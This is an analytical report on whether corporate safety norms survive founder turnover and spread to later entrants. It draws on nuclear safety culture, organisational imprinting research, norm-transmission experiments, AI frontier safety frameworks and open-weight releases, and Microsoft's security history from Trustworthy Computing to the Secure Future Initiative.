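# Does safety culture survive founder turnover and the spread of capabilities to later entrants?

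## The question and the terms it needs

A safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it takes time or money. The first developers of a hazardous technology often form one before any law requires it, partly because they understand the hazards first and partly because a small group can agree more easily. In 1974, for example, a group of molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some of the first recombinant DNA experiments. From 2023, several artificial intelligence (AI) companies published rules for testing their own most capable models. Over time, the people who set such norms retire, sell up or lose control of the firm, and other firms learn to develop the same technology.

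This report asks about both persistence, whether a safety norm lasts inside a firm after its founders give up control (founder turnover), and adoption, whether firms that acquire the capability later take up the norm. The answers can differ. Suppose the company that invents a hazardous product refuses to sell to buyers it cannot identify, and still refuses thirty years and four chief executives later. If five newer companies sell the same product to anyone, that refusal delays a malicious buyer only slightly. A pioneer might also drop its rule after a takeover, even though its competitors by then follow the rule routinely.

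A mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, keeps the two questions apart. It has a leader and a follower. The follower's capability grows through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap every month for as long as the follower is behind:

growth of follower's capability = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

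If δ were 0.1, a leader that made no further progress would lose half its lead in about seven months, even if the follower did no research. Safety does not spread this way in the model. The follower faces the same kinds of hazard as the leader, and only its own safety knowledge reduces them, so it can cause a catastrophe on its own however careful the leader has been. The scenario assumes this, but the paper also considers an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research. Whether real industries are more like the first case or the second is an empirical question, and nuclear power, biotechnology and software offer decades of evidence on it.

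### What a safety culture consists of

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl reactor accident that April. People in the industry began using the term without agreeing on what it meant. The panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known in the industry as INSAG-4, as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" that makes nuclear plant safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

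The definition covers both organisations and individuals. Managers supply a framework of policies, resources, training and clear responsibilities, and staff respond to it with what the panel called a questioning attitude. The panel thought good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It expected all firms to respond to its advice by saying "But this is what we do already", so it looked for tangible signs of safety culture. Several of these signs involve giving up time or output. A safety policy should put safety above production and project schedules where they conflict. Managers should show staff that they will accept a delay in restarting a plant. A reviewer should ask whether operators follow procedures "even when quicker methods are available".

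Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered an account of why outward signs can mislead. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three levels according to how visible each is to an observer. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applied his scheme to safety, with examples for each level:

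- Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as a safety policy statement, an award ceremony or staff wearing protective equipment.
- Espoused values are what members say they believe, for instance that safety is the top priority.
- Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that nobody states them. One might be that accidents are avoidable. Another might be that people have to take risks to hit their targets.

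An organisation can say that safety comes first while assuming that targets justify risks. The IAEA's guidance describes nearly the same case, in which a firm calls safety a priority but its employees take risks to meet production targets. It treats this mismatch as a sign that some deeper assumption is driving behaviour.

Founders influence a group's culture most at its deepest level, its shared assumptions. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, traced these assumptions to founders and leaders who imposed their own values on the group. If the group survived and thrived, its members came to take those values for granted. Safety norms are harder to reinforce this way because they contribute to success mostly by preventing accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to see and even harder to credit to anyone. A founder's taste for fast product launches,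 by contrast, may be confirmed every quarter.

Schein had doubts about the phrase "safety culture". He argued that culture belongs to groups and safety is a goal, so one firm may contain several sets of assumptions about safety. Executives watch the finances, engineers want more layers of protection, and operators want enough people to do the job. He quoted an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" and took cost to be the man's real concern. A consultant he knew uncovered the operators' assumptions by asking them which rules mattered, whether it was ever acceptable to break them, and why. In one New York case, operators left off their safety glasses in hot manholes because the glasses steamed up and they could not see. If Schein is right, a change of chief executive may alter what executives assume without altering what operators assume, and a study that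 interviews only one of these groups will get the wrong answer for the firm.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, argues that managers cannot install a culture the way they would install a component. Culture works by making some actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one when safety demands it, but people still have to take those actions.

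### The test of costly conduct

Stated values, written procedures and conduct under pressure can each survive a founder's departure even if the others do not. Stated values are the easiest to keep, since a sentence can stay on a website with no further effort. Procedures take more upkeep, but a checklist often stays in use after staff have stopped thinking about its purpose, because removing it would require a decision. Conduct can also be more careful than the written rules require, as when a crew stops work over a doubt that no rule mentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, makes a similar distinction between policy and conduct. It argues that auditors should check that safety policies exist and then find out whether the organisation actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

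These three things do not match Schein's levels neatly, because a policy statement and a worker's behaviour are both artefacts in his scheme. Still, what people do when safety requires a sacrifice is better evidence of their assumptions than anything they write down. The test of whether a norm has lasted is therefore whether the firm still makes sacrifices for it once nobody who set it is in charge. The firm might launch late, refuse a customer or leave a reactor idle for a week. Being in charge here means having control of the firm. A founder who sells the company and stays on as an adviser is no longer in charge, but one who gives up the chief executive's title and keeps a majority of the votes still is.

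The same test applies to firms that adopted the technology later. The people who set the norm were usually never in charge of these firms, so the test is whether a firm gives something up to follow it.

A firm that never has to choose between safety and its schedule looks the same whether or not its safety culture has survived, so quiet years provide no evidence. Safety spending that a law requires is evidence of the law's effect rather than the culture's. Customers and insurers can also make safety profitable, in which case a firm may keep a founder's norm for reasons unrelated to the founder. The most informative cases are those in which a firm knew about a cheaper lawful option and turned it down. These cases are rare, and outsiders seldom see the whole decision, so much of the available evidence is about values and procedures and supports weaker conclusions.

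### Imprints, spin-offs and later entrants

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take a form suited to the techniques and social conditions of the period in which they arise, and that many keep it long after that period has ended. Later writers called this process imprinting. In 2013, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it by three conditions: an organisation goes through a brief period when it is unusually open to influence, it develops features that reflect its surroundings at that time, and those features persist even though the surroundings change considerably. They allow for such periods later in an organisation's life, but the founding is the relevant one for founders' norms. Here, an imprint means a feature that a firm acquires around its founding and keeps after conditions change.

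The last part of the definition means that nobody can know whether a founding rule is an imprint until conditions have changed. Many AI companies are so young that most of their rules have not yet been through such a change. Imprinting can also preserve carelessness from the founding, just as it can preserve a questioning attitude.

A spin-off is a new firm founded by people who left an existing firm in the same field. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, is an example. Norms could spread from one firm to another through spin-offs, since the founders bring habits with them. But the founders may have left because they disliked the old firm's habits, in which case the new firm could start out stricter or looser.

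A later entrant is a developer that reaches a capability after others have shown it is possible, whatever the firm's age. Amazon, an old firm that began as an online bookseller in 1994, is a later entrant because it built large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after other companies had shown what they could do. A later entrant's age matters because an old corporation brings an imprint from another business, along with safety staff whose experience comes from that business's hazards. A start-up that enters late is still in its founding period and is perhaps easier to influence. A spin-off can also be a later entrant.

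### Frontier models, open weights and company promises

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that makes such models. A second-tier developer is one whose best models trail the frontier by months. These labels change as the field advances, so a model that led two years ago may now be ordinary, but it still has all the capabilities it had then, including any dangerous ones.

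A developer that keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sells access can refuse requests, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with the Chinese company Z.AI, distinguishes this from full open source because most such releases leave out the training data and the process that produced the model. It stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, and its corrections reach only users who choose to install them. Users can remove the safeguards with some further training (fine-tuning) and pass on the altered copy,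 although for the largest models this takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Tse and colleagues also list real benefits of open weights, such as letting outsiders check a developer's claims about safety. But open weights change who has to hold safety norms. The developer's care matters until release, after which much depends on what everyone with a copy does. Some of those people belong to no organisation that could have a safety culture.

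A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the policy might require specified protections against theft and misuse before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, which is potentially the most expensive promise in any of them. A framework is a written procedure, so publishing one does not pass the test of costly conduct, though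 declining to release a finished model because of it could.

Most such arrangements were still voluntary in early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. Two sets of public promises came before the laws. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven American companies made eight commitments, including security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts, protection of unreleased weights, and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the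 extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined whether the companies that signed the White House commitments kept them.

The wording of both documents affects whether they cover later entrants' models. Where the 2023 promises mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". The full text, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" means the summer of 2023, the threshold is fixed, and the promises can cover models from a signatory well behind today's leaders. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so its threshold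 rises as the most advanced models improve. A signatory some months behind could argue that this definition excludes its models, even if they can do everything that worried people about the leaders' models a year earlier.

The Seoul text also says that a signatory's approach "may evolve in the future", provided the company explains the change publicly. New owners or a new chief executive could therefore loosen a framework that the founders wrote and still comply by giving their reasons in public. Firms that never signed have promised nothing under either document.

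## How founders' norms reach staff who never met them

A founder can show the first few dozen employees in person what to do when a safety check would delay a launch. The norm has to reach later employees some other way. The firm might hire people who already share it, colleagues might teach it to new staff, and people who dislike it might leave. Someone might also write the check into a procedure, which staff then follow without knowing where it came from.

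### Hiring, learning, leaving and written routines

How a firm hires affects how much it must teach new staff about its norms. In the mid-1990s, a research project based at Stanford asked the founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley how they had planned to choose, motivate and supervise staff. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reported that some founders looked for skills they needed at once, some for long-term potential, and some for people who would fit in with their colleagues. The most common plan, which about a third of the founders had, selected for skills. Such a firm fills its posts quickly, but its recruits bring whatever attitude to safety they learned in their last job.

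Newcomers learn from training and from their colleagues, and the two can conflict. If new staff learn in training that anyone may stop the work, but a week later see a colleague get into trouble for doing so, they will probably believe what they saw. In Schein's terms, a course can pass on espoused values, but people pick up basic assumptions by watching others under pressure, which requires enough experienced people to watch.

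Departures affect a norm when the people who leave differ from those who stay. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the career records of 1.8 million immigrant employees at companies listed in the United States. They used survey answers from each person's country of origin as a stand-in for that person's values. Employees whose home country's values were closer to their employer's culture were less likely to leave. A national average is a poor guide to any one engineer's values, but the pattern suggests that firms gradually lose people who do not share their priorities. This protects a founder's norm only while the firm still holds it. If the firm changes direction, the people most attached to the old norm no longer fit and may become more likely to leave.

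A written routine that outlasts the attitudes behind it may come to serve a different purpose. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, followed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Staff preserved the founders' imprint while new leaders reshaped it, so it survived with a different function and outward form. The study covers only one venture, and its founders' values were not about safety, but a safety review could easily change in the same way. Founders might set up a weekly meeting to stop doubtful launches, and ten years later the meeting might mainly record why each launch was acceptable. An auditor would then find ten years of minutes, but perhaps no launch that the meeting had stopped since the founders left.

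### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

In 1991, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, who study organisations, published a computer simulation of how a firm passes on its culture. They later developed it into a book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2021). Every simulated employee has an enculturation level, a number for how closely that person's outlook matches the culture that management wants. The simulation repeats three steps:

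- The firm hires people to replace leavers and to grow. A more selective firm gets recruits who start with higher levels.
- Managers and co-workers influence each employee, which moves that employee's level up or down.
- Some employees leave, and those who match the culture poorly are more likely to go.

Researchers can then vary the growth rate, how selective hiring is, the type and extent of socialisation, and the turnover rate (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2006).

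In the simulation, even high turnover often does not wear a culture away, because many of the people who leave are those who fit worst, and their replacements are open to influence. Average fit can settle at a steady level while individuals come and go. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002), the same two researchers let the influence between two people vary with their similarity. The pattern of influence settled into a stable equilibrium despite turnover.

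Carroll and Harrison's *Come Together* (2002) used the model to simulate mergers between two firms. The two workforces took longer to become culturally alike if the merged firm was growing, and less time if it was shrinking. Integration was also faster when the buyer was large relative to the firm it bought. A small pioneer with an unusual safety norm would probably lose that norm if it were quickly integrated into a much larger buyer.

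These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that it measures culture against what management wants. That assumption matters a great deal for founder turnover, because if new owners want less caution, the hiring, teaching and departures that once preserved the founder's norm will start to replace it.

### A worked example of dilution

The following calculation is an illustration, much simpler than Harrison and Carroll's model, and its numbers do not come from any real firm. It puts attitudes to safety on a scale where the average outsider is at 0 and the founders' norm is at 1. Each year a share q of the staff leaves and headcount grows by g. A firm of 100 people with q = 0.10 and g = 0.05 loses 10 people and ends the year with 105, so it hires 15. The share of newcomers at the end of the year is

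n = (q + g) / (1 + g)

which here is 15/105, or about 14%. Newcomers start at the outside average, and socialisation closes a share s of the gap between them and the colleagues they join. Leavers are neither more nor less committed than stayers. The veterans therefore keep their full distance from the outside average and the newcomers reach only a share s of it, so each year the firm's distance shrinks by the factor

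1 − n(1 − s)

| Growth per year (g) | Leavers per year (q) | Share of gap closed (s) | Newcomers (n) | Years until the distance halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 14% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 15% | 0.5 | 58% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 15% | 0.25 | 58% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 15% | 0.9 | 58% | 11.7 |

If two firms teach their norms equally well, one that doubles in size every year, as some AI companies have, loses half of its founders' norm in about two years, while a slow-growing one takes about nine. After three years, fewer than 8% of the fast-growing firm's employees have been there since the start, compared with 63% at the slower firm.

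Very good socialisation can make up for this. In the last row, the doubling firm keeps its norm longer than the slow-growing firm does with ordinary teaching. But s probably falls when growth is fast, because more than half the staff are new and the veterans are busy. The third row shows what happens if s falls to 0.25.

The result also depends on whom the newcomers copy. In the table they copy their current colleagues, so each year's loss adds to the last and the norm eventually disappears. Suppose instead that they learn from the founders' original standard, perhaps through a training course that never changes, and move a share s of the way from the outside average to that standard. The firm's average then falls from 1 to s and stops there. With s = 0.5, half the founders' distance from the outside average survives indefinitely, and growth and turnover affect only how soon the firm reaches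 that level. This is a good reason to write a norm down early, provided people still learn from the document after the founders have gone.

### Culture scores at 6,917 companies

Li and colleagues measured company culture using transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from investors and analysts. The transcripts covered 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021. Software scored each company's language for five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork), and the sum was its culture score. To see how long differences in culture last, the researchers sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed them for ten years. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 14.2 points to 8.1, mostly in the first few years, so more than half of it remained after ten years.

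Li and colleagues also estimated how much the scores depended on the company and how much on its chief executive, using 2,587 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of larger American firms. The company accounted for 86% of the variation their model could explain, the chief executive for 13% and the year for 1%. When they repeated the analysis on 122 firms that had employed chief executives who moved from one firm to another, the company's share was 95%.

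The company's 86% share includes everything about it that stayed the same for up to twenty years, such as its products, location and type of customers, so it can't all be credited to the founders. A better test of the founding imprint uses 1,236 firms that went public in 2002 or later. A firm whose score was one standard deviation higher in the year it listed had scores 0.452 standard deviations higher in later years, after adjusting for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. This link barely weakened over time.

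Part of the reason might be that founders were still around. When the researchers excluded the years in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board, the score at listing still predicted later scores, but their estimates now imply that the link weakened by about a third over the first ten years after listing. This is the study's most direct evidence on founder turnover. However, the researchers had identified founders only for firms that had been in the S&P 1500, so the remaining data probably include smaller companies with a founder still in charge, and the link could fade faster than estimated.

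The choice of successors may help explain why culture lasts. Scores did not change significantly when a new chief executive took over from a founder, and Li and colleagues suggest that founders may choose people who suit the firm. They also found that companies with high scores tended to appoint chief executives whose surnames suggested ancestry in countries where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty. After a chief executive died, fell ill or retired, a successor who differed more from that person on this measure was more likely to leave within three years. A surname is weak evidence of anyone's attitudes, so the surname findings deserve less confidence than the rest of the study.

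Applying these findings to safety raises several problems. One is that earnings calls show what executives tell investors, which is espoused culture from only one of the groups Schein distinguished. The researchers partly answered this objection by repeating the analysis on about four million anonymous employee reviews from Glassdoor, where the company's share of the explained variation was 93%. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect only how executives talk.

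A more serious problem is that safety is not one of the five values. A safety norm may well fade sooner than a norm of innovation or quality, because its benefits are harder to see. The study's closest measure of safety was an outside rating of product safety and quality. Firms' ratings tended to improve after they hired a chief executive from an employer with a high culture score. This is evidence that culture in general affects products, but it doesn't show whether safety norms last.

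Timing is also a problem. Half of the firms with known dates were more than nine years old when they listed, and the study has no earlier scores for most of them. In the worked example, a firm that doubled every year for four years would already have lost about three-quarters of its founders' norm. If it then listed and grew more slowly, its score might look very stable. The researchers found similar persistence in private companies, but they started from each company's first available Glassdoor reviews, not its founding.

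### When someone changes the founder's plan

The Silicon Valley project studied younger firms, typically six years old, and found much less stability. Baron and colleagues compared each founder's original plan for employing people with the current chief executive's plan. They looked at three elements: how the firm selected staff, what it relied on to keep them (interesting work, a sense of belonging or money) and how it supervised them. Among firms whose founder was still chief executive, 64% had kept all three elements, compared with only 24% of firms where someone else had taken over.

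This is quite different from what *Set in Stone* describes, but the two can be reconciled. A chief executive's ideas about employment may change faster than a company's habits do. Young firms also change their plans more, and boards may replace founders because the original plan has stopped working.

Firms that changed more elements of the plan had higher staff turnover. Among the 101 firms that supplied usable figures for 1991 to 1995, about 13% of employees left in an average year. Baron and colleagues estimated that annual turnover was 3.9 percentage points higher at a firm that changed all three elements than at one that changed none. That figure is too low because their regression predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two predictions instead of squaring each prediction before subtracting. With this corrected, the same regression gives turnover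 of about 7% a year for the unchanged firm and 21% for the other.

The extra departures came mostly from the longest-serving employees, which the researchers attributed to "old guard disenchantment". These are the worst people to lose for a safety norm, because newcomers would have learned it from them. In the worked example, q rises while s falls. Firms that moved to formal rules and procedures also tended to lose more people than those that kept their plan. A company that turns its founders' habits into written policy could therefore drive away some of the staff who had those habits.

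Baron and colleagues could not date the changes, so some firms may have changed their plan because people were already leaving. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a later study of firms from the same project, dealt with this problem by recording the plans first and then tracking 154 firms until 2001. By then, 28 had failed. Firms that had changed the founder's plan failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to the failure rate. Some firms may already have been in trouble when they changed their plan, so the change itself might not have caused the failures.

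If firms that abandon their founders' norms fail more often, studies of surviving firms will make those norms look more durable than they are. Li and colleagues checked for this by analysing companies that had left the stock market, and got similar results. But those companies had survived long enough to list, while many of the Silicon Valley firms failed before doing so.

### Norms that outlast everyone who started them

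When a norm survives in a company, it is hard to tell whether staff passed it on or each new generation found that it still made sense. In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell separated the two explanations by using a norm that was plainly wrong. They showed small groups a stationary point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move. People left to themselves judged that it moved about four inches. In one version of the experiment, three of the four people in the first group were working for the experimenters and said 15 or 16 inches. After each round, one person left and a new one joined, until all the accomplices had gone.

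The exaggerated estimates continued for several rounds after that, so people were passing on a norm whose originators had left. But each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already there, and the estimates eventually returned to normal. The same process occurs in the worked example, where newcomers copy their colleagues imperfectly and the losses add up.

MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), tested whether a more reasonable norm would last longer. Their accomplices gave a range of estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 inches in others, while groups without accomplices settled on about 4 to 6 inches. By the fourth round after the last accomplice left, when nobody in the group had met one, 72% of estimates in the 12-inch groups were still within the accomplices' range, compared with 5% in the 18-inch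 groups. Four rounds later, the figures had fallen to 27% and 2%. There were only two groups of each kind, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

Unlike these estimates, safety norms usually take effort to follow. A 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, comes closer to testing such norms. In groups of three, each player chose a number without talking to the others, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. The experimenters assigned some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and explained it to every new member. Groups with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, even though other procedures would have worked just as well. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to something easier by the fourth generation.

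This suggests that a firm may not be able to preserve a norm by giving every newcomer the founders' original instructions. The players received the instructions afresh each time and still dropped them when an easier method worked. A safety check that slows people down looks much like the complicated procedure to anyone who has never seen the accident it prevents. But the players had no manager and nothing to lose, while a firm can promote people who carry out the check and dismiss those who skip it.

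## What happened to safety after leaders or owners changed

A new leader or owner may stop rewarding people who carry out safety checks, so it matters what else keeps the checks going. Microsoft had a founder's memo, a written engineering process and a central team, all of which later executives could change. The US Navy had an office whose powers became law. When American nuclear power plants were sold, a strict regulator remained and the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped. By contrast, nuclear safety at Northeast Utilities deteriorated without any sale.

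### Microsoft's memo and the process it produced

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates emailed every Microsoft employee to announce that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He told staff to "choose security" when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the memo in full. Gates had handed the job of chief executive to Steve Ballmer two years earlier, and *Gates* (Fisher, 2002) gave his titles as chairman and chief software architect.

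The memo was a late reform by a founder, written when Microsoft was 26 years old. Gates acknowledged that the company had won customers by adding features, so if its founders left a lasting culture, it was probably closer to "features first" than to "security first". The reform followed a year in which the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's products. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes it as the company's third security initiative in twelve months, but the first to cover every product group. Gates's argument was partly commercial, since he thought customers would not buy the new features unless they trusted the software.

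Microsoft gave up development time to work on security. About 7,000 programmers were due to stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, a conference slide that cites the *New York Times*. Microsoft later moved developers from the next version of Windows to a large security update for Windows XP, which added to the new version's delays.

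Training and one-off reviews could not cover every product. Michael Howard, an engineer who had briefed Gates on security flaws before the memo, described the problem in a collection of recollections that Microsoft published for its twentieth anniversary. His small team had been advising product groups one at a time, and this "simply wasn't scalable". The company's answer was the Security Development Lifecycle, a process that it made compulsory for most of its products in 2004. In outline, it works like this:

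- Developers take security training before they start.
- While designing a product, they map how data moves through it and list the ways an attacker could abuse each part. This is called threat modelling.
- The team sets a "bug bar", a level of severity above which it must fix a security flaw before release.
- Software tools scan the code for known kinds of mistake, and testers feed the product malformed input to see whether it fails safely.
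- Security reviewers check the work before release and can send it back.

The process can delay a team's launch at the bug bar and the final review. These two steps also turn Gates's general instruction into decisions that engineers have to make even if they never read the memo.

Gates stopped working full-time at Microsoft in 2008 and gave up the chairmanship in February 2014, when Satya Nadella became chief executive. That September, the company broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, the central team that had run the reform. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) described this as effectively a shutdown, part of a plan to cut about 18,000 jobs across the company. An undisclosed number of the group's staff lost their jobs, and the rest moved to the cloud division or the legal department. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's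 Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some security experts worried Microsoft was giving security less weight.

Scott Charney, who ran the group, disagreed in a post for Microsoft (2014). He wrote that he had designed the changes himself and that his team would keep its company-wide responsibility for the development process. He argued that procedures built for boxed software with a three-year release cycle were not enough for online services that change constantly, and that his staff would have more influence inside the engineering division that mattered most. A risk of this arrangement is that reviewers come to depend on the executive whose launches they may need to delay.

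The written process outlasted Gates and the group. In the anniversary collection, Mark Cartwright, a security manager, described how the company had reworked the bug bar, threat modelling and tools for cloud services while keeping a single process for all products. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who had looked for flaws in Windows for most of those twenty years, thought exploitable bugs had become harder to find, although there were more places to look. Microsoft chose the contributors, so the collection is weak evidence of how well the process worked, but better evidence that it still existed after twenty years, under Gates's second successor.

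### The stolen key and the Review Board's finding

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructed how this happened. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to study serious cyber incidents.

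The hackers had a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, which works like a pass, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens that the service accepts as genuine. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but they stopped after the work contributed to a large cloud outage in 2021. Microsoft had not finished building an automatic replacement system, and it had no system to alert staff to old keys still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts too.

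The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a post giving a probable explanation. It soon realised it had no evidence for a crucial part of that explanation, but didn't correct the post until the following March.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. It quoted Gates's memo, wrongly describing him as chief executive at the time, and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

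In one of the two comparisons behind this conclusion, the Board set Microsoft's conduct in 2023 against what Gates had written in 2002. It did not measure how the company behaved in, say, 2006, when the reform was new and Gates still worked there. Its evidence therefore shows only that conduct in 2023 fell short of the earlier words, whereas "drifted" implies a decline from an earlier standard of conduct. Even the managers' decision to stop replacing keys after an outage does not clearly fall short of what Gates wrote, because he had listed availability alongside security as an aim of Trustworthy Computing, and they were favouring one of his aims over another.

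The Board's other comparison, with rival cloud companies, is stronger. Other large providers had controls that would have blocked or exposed this intrusion. Google, for example, redesigned its identity system after a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 that targeted it and more than two dozen other companies. The comparison also bears on the main rival explanation for Microsoft's failure, the move to cloud services. The 2002 reform dealt mostly with writing secure code, but much of what went wrong in 2023, including old keys, missing alarms and limited logs, concerned running a service. A company could follow Gates's process faithfully and still run a service badly. The move to the cloud therefore explains why the old process was insufficient, as Charney had said in 2014, but not why Microsoft took longer than its rivals to supplement it. The rivals' advantage may still have had little to do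 with culture, since Google had always run online services and Microsoft had older systems to maintain for existing customers.

A former employee's account comes closer to showing whether Microsoft would protect security when doing so was costly. In *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024), Andrew Harris recalled finding a weakness in a Microsoft login product, used by millions of people, that could let intruders pose as legitimate employees. He said colleagues agreed that the problem was serious but opposed fixing it quickly, and that the company feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness against US agencies, including the one responsible for nuclear weapons. If Harris is right, managers knew about the risk and chose the cheaper option, despite the instruction to do the opposite in the memo years earlier.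 This is one person's account of one decision, though, and nobody has compiled similar decisions from Gates's time for comparison.

Microsoft's history is good evidence that a procedure can survive a founder's departure while the company's conduct falls short of the founder's stated priority. It is much weaker evidence that the departure caused the shortfall, because the change of leaders, the break-up of the central team and the growth of the cloud business all happened within a few years of each other.

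### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the Board's report. The company's first response to the report emphasised the attackers. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that Microsoft appreciated the Board's work on well-funded state hackers who faced no meaningful deterrence (*Cyber review board blames cascading Microsoft failures for Chinese hack*). By June 2024 its tone had changed, and its president told a congressional committee in written testimony that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*).

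By then, Nadella had sent all staff a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, in which he told employees who faced a trade-off between security and another priority to "Do security", even if it meant delaying new features. Gates had given almost the same instruction 22 years earlier, and Nadella would have had little reason to repeat it if it had still governed behaviour.

The new programme differs from the old one mainly in how it holds executives to account. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft tied part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, placed deputy security officers alongside the engineering teams, and promised weekly reviews by top executives and quarterly reviews by the board. Smith testified that the company had added 1,600 security engineers in a year and had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work. Microsoft's *Securing our future*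 (2025) describes the effort as equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

Microsoft faced an early test in the same month as the testimony. It had planned to launch Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen, with a new range of computers. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the saved data. Microsoft first made the feature optional, then withdrew it from the launch, and did not release it generally until 2025. The company delayed a prominent product, but it did so after a public outcry and while Congress was watching, so it is unclear what it would have done if the researchers had said nothing.

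In 2024, Microsoft aimed to protect every user account with a form of login that resists phishing (tricking people into handing over their credentials). By July 2026, this covered 99.97% of user and device combinations, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The company had also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, and over 99% of full-time employees had taken its compulsory training. Other goals were further off. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three objectives as having reached their target, three as close, and twelve as having made what the company called significant progress. In interviews for *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026), executives said the effort to improve security culture was working.

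All of these figures come from Microsoft, and they mostly describe controls, which this report counts as procedures. A company with almost any culture could reach a 99% training completion rate. No outside body has repeated the Board's review. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so they never followed up on their finding.

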